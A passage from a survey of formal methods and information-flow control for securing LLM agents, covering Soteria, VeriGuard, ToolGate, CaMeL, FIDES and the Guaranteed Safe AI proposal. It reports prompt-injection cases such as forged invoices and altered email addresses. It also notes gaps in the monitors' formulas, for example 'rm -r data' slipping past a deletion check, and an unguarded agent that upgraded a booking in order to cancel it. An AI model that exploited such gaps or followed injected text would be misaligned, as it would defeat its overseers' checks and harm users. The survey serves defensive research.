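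Neither mode prevents extraction errors. In a fuller version of the cancellation plan, the planner supplies the customer's reason for cancelling. If an insured customer has changed their mind but the planner writes "weather", which the insurance covers, the plan follows a fully verified path to a forbidden cancellation.

### What 100 per cent conformance measures

He and colleagues used 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. A language model drafted them, and the researchers checked them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. The appendix lists all 98 as the evaluation set, and the monitor enforces the same formulas.

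For 96 of the 98 formulas, the monitor can use the proposed call and the earlier trace to decide whether to block the call, so the absence of violations shows only that the monitor works. The other two formulas require the agent to read a file back after writing or editing it. A monitor cannot force the agent to do this, so the absence of violations of these two is evidence about the agent's behaviour.

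The measure also affects the comparison with other systems, because a baseline loses credit for a completed task if it breaks one of the formulas, which Soteria cannot do. Under the benchmark's own test of task completion, which is independent of the formulas, Soteria still leads clearly with Opus on the airline and retail tasks, but only equals AgentSpec on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini.

While auditing the results, the researchers corrected some formulas and added missing ones. This improves the formulas, but it also means that they were not fixed before the test. Comparing the published formulas with the airline's policy shows that some differences remain:

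- The cancellation formula accepts any insured customer, whatever the reason for cancelling. The rules for the same airline in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) do include the reason.
- Compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formulas accept either amount in both cases, so an agent could pay $100 for a delay.
- No formula requires the customer's explicit "yes", which appears in the conversation and not in the tool calls.
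- The formula for flown trips requires a call to one particular tool. An agent that established the same fact from the flight's status would break the formula without breaking the policy.

In one run, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, since business-class tickets are always eligible for cancellation. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But the policy allows cabin upgrades on unflown trips and does not ban cancelling afterwards. The formulas would also allow this sequence if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and ran the flown check. To prevent it, the airline would have to add a rule.

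The Toolathlon formulas have similar gaps. One is meant to block commands that delete whole directories, such as "rm -rf", by searching each command for four pieces of text. The command "rm -r data" contains none of them, so the formula allows it, although the command deletes the directory "data" and its contents.

Counting wrong changes independently of the monitor's formulas would help find such gaps. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reports that an unchecked agent made wrong changes to the airline's database in 54 of 100 runs. In 35 of those runs it only made extra changes, in 9 it used the right tools with wrong arguments, and in 10 it did both. The same count for Soteria would show how many harmful changes its 24 formulas fail to cover.

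The monitor also gives only partial protection against a tool that breaks its contract. It compares each result with the tool's postcondition and ends the run if they disagree, but by then the tool has already acted. If Cancel-Resv cancelled the wrong reservation, the monitor could stop the agent from doing anything further but could not restore the booking.

### Proving the monitor's code

A proof can also concern the program that decides whether to allow a call. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model translate a security request into a Python function and a set of formal constraints. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove

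{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that if the preconditions C_pre hold, running the function p will make the postconditions C_post true. Before each action, another language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's data.

The proof thus shows that the code satisfies its constraints, but the constraints or the arguments may still be wrong. Miculicich and colleagues say that users have to check the constraints themselves. On a benchmark of forbidden web actions, VeriGuard with GPT-4o still missed about 1 per cent of violations, and about 9 per cent of the actions it refused were in fact permitted.

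The experiments do not show a measurable benefit from the proof. In a test with four kinds of attack, 53.5 per cent of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. Writing the policy function reduced this to about 10 per cent, and further stages of clarification and testing reduced it to zero before the verifier ran. A language model that judged each action also stopped every attack, although agents completed fewer tasks. The proof may still matter for rare inputs that the benchmark does not contain.

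Miculicich and colleagues also compared ways of responding to a violation. When the system only told the agent about the violation and asked for a new plan, 11.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. When it also blocked the offending tool call, no attacks succeeded, and agents completed 63.3 per cent of their tasks. Agents completed only 44.6 per cent when the system blocked the call without an explanation. As in Soteria, blocking the call provides the security, and guidance helps the agent finish its task.

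### Contracts without a plan

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks tool contracts only at run time. It keeps a store of trusted facts and lets the agent call a tool only if these facts satisfy the tool's precondition. It adds the result to the store only if the result satisfies the postcondition. It does not prove in advance that a sequence of calls will reach the goal or obey a policy.

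The checks nevertheless improved the results. On MCP-Universe benchmark tasks that use real services, GPT-5.2 averaged a success rate of 57.0 per cent with both checks, 52.5 per cent without preconditions, 46.2 per cent without postconditions and 37.6 per cent without either. The contracts rejected 29.4 per cent of all calls. Many of the rejected results were empty replies that the service had marked as successful.

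A contract can also reject a useful result. In one example, a user asks about the weather in New York, and a tool correctly returns the temperature and "sunny". ToolGate discards the reply because the contract also requires the humidity, and it calls a second weather service. Calling another tool is harmless when the tools only read data, but it would be dangerous for payments. If a payment went through but the confirmation lacked a required field, the store of trusted facts would not record the payment, and ToolGate could try another payment tool.

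### Model checking of written plans

Soteria's planner writes in a language the verifier can read. Other systems start with a plan in ordinary English and have to translate it first. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns the plan into a state-transition model, with one variable for each fact and another for the current step. The language model also writes the goal as a temporal formula, F(goal), which means that the goal eventually becomes true. NuSMV, a model checker, then searches the transition model for a run that violates the formula.

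With GPT-5, this method classified plans as valid or invalid with an F1 score of 96.3 per cent. (F1 combines the share of accepted plans that are valid with the share of valid plans that the method accepts.) The score excludes the 6.87 per cent of cases that ended without a verdict, mainly because of faulty code. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, without any formal step, it scored 99.65 per cent, gave a verdict every time and took about a third as long.

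The formal method therefore added errors on this simplified benchmark. It may still have an advantage, because people can inspect the transition model and the formula, and NuSMV reliably checks whether the model satisfies the formula. But Ramani and colleagues found that some transition models passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan, so the proof was about a different plan.

*VeriPlan* (2025) gives the user a larger role. Users confirm the rules and decide how strictly each one applies. A model checker then tests the plan, and the language model revises any plan that breaks a rule. According to He and colleagues, VeriPlan's plans are sequences without branches, so they cannot express "cancel only if the check succeeds". Soteria's plans can branch, but they are short. Dantas and colleagues found no study that applied model checking to realistic long tasks, such as software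 repairs, whose plans may involve hundreds of actions.

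## Restricting what untrusted data can influence: CaMeL and information-flow control

Solvers, monitors and verified plans mostly check what a call does, not where its arguments came from. A payment can satisfy every rule about amounts and approvals even though its account number comes from a forged invoice. Information-flow control attaches a label to each value, passes the label on to everything computed from that value, and uses the labels to decide which calls may run.

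The main use of information-flow control in agents is to defend against prompt injection, an attack in which text that a model is only supposed to read, such as an email, contains instructions that the model then follows. The attack is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the data it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

### One request through CaMeL

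CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps the model that chooses the actions away from untrusted text. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three parts:

- The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python.
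- The quarantined model has no tools. The program calls it like a function to extract or summarise something, and stores the answer in a variable whose content the privileged model never sees.
- The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It records each value's sources and permitted readers. Before each call, it runs a policy, a short Python function that reads the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

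Suppose Ana asks her agent to send the budget to the treasurer, whose address is in the meeting notes. People outside the company can edit the notes. The privileged model writes a program with four steps:

| Step | Source of the resulting value | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the notes | Shared file, untrusted | Everyone at the meeting |
| 2. Have the quarantined model find the treasurer's address | The notes, untrusted | Everyone at the meeting |
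| 3. Read the budget | Company files, trusted | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
| 4. Send the budget to the address | – | – |

The email policy requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of what the agent sends. An email to Ben goes out, but if someone has replaced his address with one outside the company, the interpreter stops the program at step 4. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also uses an altered recipient address to illustrate CaMeL's protection. However, if someone has replaced Ben's address with Chloe's, the budget goes to the wrong colleague, because she is also a permitted reader.

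A stricter policy could require the address itself to come from a trusted source. This would block both substitutions, but also Ana's honest request, because the address always comes from the notes.

In this example the block comes after three harmless steps, but in a longer program the earlier steps may already have changed something. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore translate the program into a finite-state model and check it with a model checker before any tool runs. Under the stricter policy, this check would reject Ana's program, and the privileged model would receive the violating path and could try to repair the program. The same check covers rules about whole runs, such as a rule that the agent must eventually close every ticket it opens. Rules that depend on concrete values, such as whether Ben may read the budget, can still only be checked at run time. *SPA* (2026) also follows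 labels through a complete plan in advance. Its verifier applies the same restrictions to both branches of the plan because it is not yet determined which one will run.

### What untrusted text can and cannot change

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's central property control-flow integrity. It means the agent's tool calls always follow a program determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Nothing in the notes can make Ana's agent delete a file or send a second email, because her program contains neither call.

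Untrusted text can still influence three things:

- It can decide which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program creates a calendar event whenever the notes mention a deadline, anyone who can edit the notes can cause that event.
- It can change the content of a value. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary.
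- It can supply any argument that the policy accepts, such as Chloe's address.

The protection therefore depends on how specific the program is. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026, *The LLMbda Calculus*) tested CaMeL with its policies switched off on a task in which the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file. In two runs, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents could trigger any of them, and the attack succeeded. Control-flow integrity still held by Peters-Gill and colleagues' definition, because every branch was already in the program.

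The notes are not part of the privileged model's input, so its program cannot depend on them. The quarantined model may write anything, including what an attacker wants, but its answer is stored in a variable that carries the label of the notes. This argument covers every possible answer, so it doesn't require defining a set of dangerous conversations or proving anything about a neural network. The privileged model can still misunderstand Ana and write the wrong program, and then only the policies limit the damage.

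### The trusted interpreter and a verified alternative

The argument assumes complete mediation, correct policies, correct labels on the data that tools return, and an interpreter that passes the labels on correctly. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no theorem to support the last assumption. Its Python code in effect defines its rules for labels, and its creators describe formalisation as a "crucial direction" for further work.

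Garby and colleagues found cases in which a value in the interpreter ends up with a less restrictive label than it should have, and they found that some of the surrounding software is not tracked at all. Because the policies rely on labels, these gaps can allow a call that a policy was meant to block.

Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language in which every operation passes labels on. They proved in the proof assistant Lean that secret data cannot affect the probabilities of public outputs, except through whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes during a run. It also applies to the actual interpreter that calls the model, whereas many proofs cover only a simplified description of the software. Developers still have to label data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. The proof also assumes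 that all data sources are part of the program, but real external services are not.

### The cost in completed tasks

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and chat applications, and attacks hidden in the data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that task completion fell by up to 30 per cent in the original evaluations of CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES. According to Garby and colleagues, two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. One replaced the payment instructions in a file that the user had told the agent to follow, a kind of attack that CaMeL's creators exclude from its scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted this as a successful attack.

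Two teams with competing systems reran CaMeL in 2026. Garby and colleagues used only the 16 banking tasks and attempted each three times. The table gives their results with GPT-5.2, including those for Randori, the agent they built in LLMbda.

| Test | System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all 97 tasks | CaMeL | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
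| Garby and colleagues, banking | CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | Randori | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

The agent in *SecureClaw* (2026) completed 59 of the 97 tasks. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL's software to their test, which may explain part of the difference. In the banking test, CaMeL's policies nearly halved the number of completed tasks, but the confidence intervals are wide because there were only 16 different tasks. With the policies on, these later results do not support the description in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* of CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's.

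CaMeL stopped most attacks even without policies. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack require a call that a program for the user's task would not normally contain. Separating the two models is usually enough to stop these attacks. The policies matter for the other 47, where the user's task needs the same kind of call as the attack.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, measured the effect of the separation alone by running CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for groups of agents. The share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for tool results it has not seen. The researchers had to add a description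 of each tool's output format to make this workable.

They also adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents. Averaged over the five models, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so this test cannot show a benefit for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as evidence of general robustness, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in large-scale tests. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks a benchmark includes.

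The attacks that still succeeded exploited a limit of the guarantee that arises when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent treats the request as coming from a trusted user, even if it contains text from an untrusted source, so each agent can satisfy control-flow integrity while the group as a whole does not. Peters-Gill and colleagues solved this by sending instructions and data separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded after this change, and the share of tasks completed on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

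### FIDES: labels in an ordinary agent loop

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose one call at a time instead of writing a program first. A label has two parts. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality is the set of people who may read the value. A value z computed from x and y receives the label

ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

where ⊔ combines the restrictions. The result is untrusted if either input is, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dan another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

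FIDES enforces two basic policies. A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to make it came from trusted data, and a policy can also require that the call's arguments come from trusted data. A call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

The conversation with the model also has a label, so once the model has read an untrusted email, everything it proposes afterwards counts as untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, which the model can pass to tools or to a quarantined model without seeing their contents. The model may open a variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks later consequential calls.

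There is also a compromise for tasks such as "if an email asks for a meeting, create the event". The quarantined model reads the email but may answer only yes or no, which gives an attacker one bit of influence. A developer can decide that this is acceptable. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the main model passes to the calendar without reading.

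Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of secret data into public places. This property does not cover what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of calls. They argue that preventing such inferences too would require forbidding almost every public action after the agent has read a secret.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a competing tracker, tested FIDES on scenarios that the competing tracker's developers wrote. FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases in which data affected a later call only through the agent's choices, a kind of flow that Costa and colleagues exclude from their guarantee. It also raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases in which the data had no influence.

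Costa and colleagues tested agents on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. After they excluded misjudged cases, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES without the policy checks still allowed 21, and no attacks succeeded with the checks on. The guarantee therefore comes from the checks, while the hidden variables help the agent finish tasks under them. In the table, a task depends on data if the agent has to read a tool's result to know which calls to make.

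| Application | Tasks that depend on data | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the ordinary agent in every category except travel. Few travel tasks depend on data, and GPT-4o struggled with them mainly because it handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. In banking and chat, a better model can recover only part of the loss, because many of the tasks require the agent to act on what it reads.

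### Labels on tools and a check in Alloy

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies information-flow control to mistakes as well as attacks. In its main example, which involves no attacker, a calendar agent moves a work meeting that clashes with the user's medical appointment, and then mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues.

They begin with a method of hazard analysis used in aviation. The developer lists the people whom the agent affects, what each of them values, and which behaviour could cause a loss. For the calendar agent, this leads to two specifications:

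- An email must not contain data that is private to someone other than the recipient, unless the user agrees.
- After every change to an event, the agent must immediately email each participant.

Enforcing the first specification requires labels. Doshi and colleagues propose to make them compulsory in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The labels would state what each tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A label of "unsure" could trigger a question to the user. The second specification is an obligation, and a monitor cannot make an agent fulfil obligations.

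To test the idea, they described the tools, labels and rules in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches all possible traces up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found a trace in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found no violation and still found useful traces, such as creating an event, moving it and notifying the participants.

The check is exhaustive only up to its length limit, and it applies to a model of the tools that assumes every label is correct. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

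### Labels, approvals and tasks that depend on untrusted data

One objection to information-flow control is that writing policies and labelling data takes work. Kolluri and colleagues reply that FIDES's two basic policies are enough for most practical cases, including AgentDojo. Some labels can be taken from existing records. For example, an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients. Integrity is harder to label. In their AgentDojo test, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company doesn't have a list of future attacks, so it would have to mark far more data as untrusted or risk missing an untrusted source.

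Labels also tend to spread, because a cautious system gives each result the labels of all its inputs, including inputs that had no effect on it. *Sightline* (2026) calls this label creep and presents a method that estimates which inputs influenced a call and drops the labels of the rest. In its tests, almost all the calls that carried out an attack kept the label of the text that had caused them, and an integrity policy would have stopped every attack. Dropping labels this way could make agents considerably more useful, but any guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of the estimates.

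A second objection concerns approvals. When a policy blocks a call, the system can ask the user, and people who receive many such requests start to approve them without reading. Kolluri and colleagues answer that agents without labels have to ask even more often. GitHub Copilot Chat in the editor Visual Studio Code, for example, asks before every call that does more than read. Previous evaluations compared a protected agent that never asks for approval with an unprotected one that in effect has unlimited approvals. Kolluri and colleagues instead count

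approvals needed = Σ v(τᵢ)

where v(τᵢ) is the number of calls in trace τᵢ that break the policy, and the sum covers all the tasks that the agent completed. On AgentDojo, basic information-flow control reduced this number by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the model knows the policies and can plan around them, reduced it by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

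Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse data, which marks it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But that endorsement covers the whole email, including any job an attacker has added. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals only in runs without attacks and assumed the user would grant them, so their results do not show whether users would notice a malicious request.

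Information-flow control has the most difficulty with tasks in which the user wants the agent to follow untrusted data. If the user says "pay the bill in this file", the agent has to take the amount and the account from the file, which is labelled untrusted whether the bill is genuine or forged. Both successful attacks on Randori were on tasks of this type. Randori's programs can endorse data themselves, and in these runs they had endorsed the file. When Garby and colleagues removed this option, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks that required the agent to act on a file. With Qwen3.7-plus, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 of 48.

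Garby and colleagues defend endorsement by arguing that it makes exceptions visible. The model writes each exception into the program before the agent reads any untrusted data, so a person or another program can review the exception first. A policy could also limit payments to known accounts or to a maximum amount, but the agent would still pay a forged bill within those limits.

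## The proposal to prove safety in the world: Guaranteed Safe AI

An agent that pays a forged bill within its limits breaks no rule, but the user still loses the money. A proof that rules out such losses would have to cover what happens after the call. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety-critical AI systems need such proofs, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. It is a position paper without experiments, and its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

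### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal adds three components to an AI system:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

The verifier can approve the whole system in advance or check each output before it takes effect. The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should overestimate what could happen. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

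Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications that relate inputs to outputs from those that relate inputs to outcomes. Solvers, monitors and verified plans mostly deal with outputs. Soteria, for example, proves that every cancellation in a plan follows a check of whether the flight has been flown, but its model of the world covers nothing beyond the tool contracts. Proving an outcome such as "no customer loses a trip they still wanted" would require a model of what customers want and of who else might write in their name.

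Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot guarantee safety. One reason is that they expect powerful AI systems to create new situations, so later inputs will differ from the tested ones.

### Levels of rigour

For each component, the paper ranks possible approaches by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table shows some of the levels.

| Component | Low | Middle | High |
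|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that works as a black box | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: rules in English that a black-box AI system interprets | 3: hand-written formulas for limited properties | 7: a complete formula for everything people might want in any context |
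| Verifier (0 to 10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

Level 5 for the world model means having no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. A proof that a program adds numbers correctly can reach this level, but a proof that a drug will not harm a patient cannot, because every drug is poisonous in some possible world.

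Dalrymple and colleagues consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches at least Level 8, where it can calculate how much of the range of possible situations it has not yet covered. But a high level in one component does not make up for a low level in another. For example, a Level 9 proof that relies on a Level 1 simulator establishes only how the AI system performs in that simulator.

### A medication order

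One of the paper's examples is a medical agent that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments. Its world model would describe the human body and the environmental factors that contribute to disease. Even a much smaller task needs an extensive world model.

Suppose a hospital's agent is allowed to order up to 4,000 mg of a certain painkiller per day, and it orders the full amount. A monitor can prove from the tool call's arguments alone that the order is within the limit, but this does not establish that the dose is safe for the patient.

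Suppose the safe dose also depends on weight and is at most 75 mg per kilogram. The daily dose d then has to satisfy

d ≤ min(4,000, 75w)

where w is the patient's weight. If the medical record gives 55 kg, the verifier approves 4,000 mg. If the patient has since lost weight and now weighs 40 kg, the safe limit is 3,000 mg. The proof is valid, but the dose is a third too high. A more cautious model could allow for any weight between 40 and 55 kg, and the verifier would then approve at most 3,000 mg. Someone still has to decide that 40 kg is low enough.

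Allergies are even easier to add to the formula, but it is harder to establish whether a patient has one. An empty allergy list can mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked. The hospital could require an entry confirming that a nurse asked, but patients who have never taken the drug may not know they are allergic to it.

Other drugs can change how quickly the body removes the painkiller, so the model now has to describe what happens in the blood. A standard approximation is

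C = R / CL

where C is the average long-run concentration, R the rate at which the drug enters the blood, and CL the clearance, which is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug per hour. If the patient absorbs all of a daily 3,000 mg, R is 125 mg per hour. With a clearance of 12.5 litres per hour, the concentration is 10 mg per litre, which is below an assumed danger level of 15. If a second drug halves the clearance, the concentration rises to 20.

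The verifier still only has to compare a number with a limit. But the result now depends on a complete list of the patient's drugs, how each one affects clearance, and a clearance value that the hospital may never have measured for this patient.

Caution does not always solve the problem. Suppose the painkiller works only above 8 mg per litre, and the patient's clearance could be anywhere between 6 and 15 litres per hour. To rule out an overdose at the lowest clearance, R must be at most 15 × 6 = 90 mg per hour. To guarantee pain relief at the highest clearance, R must be at least 8 × 15 = 120 mg per hour. No dose satisfies both conditions, so the verifier has to reject every order. A blood test that narrows the range of possible clearances would help, but a better proof technique would not.

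The model also has to include the staff. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest listing possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them, without estimating how likely each one is. The guarantee covers a nurse giving every dose twice only if that behaviour is listed, and listing it halves the largest dose that the verifier can approve.

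### The claim that proof is the only path

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, had made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). That paper argues that building systems to provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI).

One premise of their argument is that even the most intelligent system cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do something provably impossible. People could therefore demand a proof for each action an AI system recommends, even if nobody understands how the system works. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code, so they would have to trust only that code and not the AI system that wrote the proof.

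In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small demonstration in which a neural network learned to add numbers and an automated method turned what it had learned into Python code. The verifier Dafny then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. Tegmark also proposed banning AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law requires such bounds for new drugs.

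The argument also depends on the premise that physical, digital and social systems can all be modelled precisely. The addition example does not support this, because addition works the same way in every possible world. The 2024 paper is more cautious on both points. It treats precise models of people as doubtful, and it accepts that there may be other ways to get quantitative guarantees, such as extracting an understandable decision procedure from the AI system and proving properties of that procedure.

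### Incomplete models and unknown starting conditions

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He argues that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get models and data about initial conditions accurate enough to derive strong guarantees. He adds that engineers have known about such limits for decades, and is puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

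An older objection is that a proof could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel raising this worry. It seems less serious than the lack of data. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those limits. But they concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells. For the hospital patient, the missing information is likewise data, such as a weight or a clearance value.

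Their main answer to uncertainty is to include it in the guarantee. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, and the verifier has proved that the system meets the specification for n steps. The system should then meet it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the hospital's model is wrong for at most one order in 10,000, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 orders will all meet the specification. The remaining 10 per cent comes entirely from ε, the bound on the model's error rate, which the proof does not supply. By the 3/n rule for clean test records, the hospital would need about 30,000 independent predictions without an error to support this value of ε. It could reuse the tested model for each new version of the agent, which is an advantage over testing every version from the beginning. But the bound also has to hold for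 the orders the agent chooses, which may differ from those doctors used to write.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that any AI system able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate world models should be possible by the time such systems exist. This does not follow directly, because a system can predict well without a model that people can audit. A safety proof also has to cover everything that might go wrong, while a plan needs to work only once. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes these explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them.

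### Harms without a formula

Some specifications are hard to write even if the model is good. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The paper's specification for the medical agent describes precise diagnosis and effective treatment in English rather than in a formula.

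A measurable substitute, such as the painkiller's concentration in the blood, can make a formula possible. But the paper warns that substitutes that normally track harm may stop doing so when an AI system optimises for them. A neural network could also recognise the concept and supply its answer to the formula, but the guarantee would then depend on an unverified network again.

The paper suggests starting with narrow tasks, such as building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Such guarantees are useful and much more realistic than guarantees about what happens afterwards, largely because they restrict only what a device does. A synthesiser, for example, can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences. The paper also proposes a more ambitious agent that would verify that the risk of harmful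 uses of a sequence stays below a set limit. This verification would require a model of how molecular structure leads to disease.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that modelling biology to this standard would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The figure is rhetorical, but he points to real gaps, such as RNA whose function nobody knows. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks developers who built only such tools, instead of generally capable AI, could not compete.

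Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with all three components. It could write models for experts to review, look for cases where two candidate specifications conflict, and search for proofs. By late 2026 there was much more evidence that AI could help with proof search than with the other two tasks.

### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple originally directed. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let other AI systems act only with verified safety guarantees. It intended to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the gatekeeper's machine learning. Other teams would apply the gatekeeper to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work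 on quantitative guarantees for such applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. He therefore saw much less value in a dedicated machine-learning team than he had at the start, and he had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team.

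ARIA later dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems, although existing projects could finish. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main web page, events had disproved the original plan's assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Under that assumption, a gatekeeper could have offered a safer way to use such AI.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA has redirected the £18 million to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where earlier work gives some grounds for optimism. In a US defence research agency (DARPA) programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks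 by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. In its call for proposals, described on the *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA asks for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system. This is a good design because attackers can look for assumptions that fail in practice.

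The programme's public pages describe aims and activities but report no measured reduction in harm. The most detailed example is a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of supply processes, and was still working with companies to build and test its tools. Ammann expects the programme to run until the end of 2027, so the lack of results does not mean it has failed. She acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

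### Software proofs and open-ended agents

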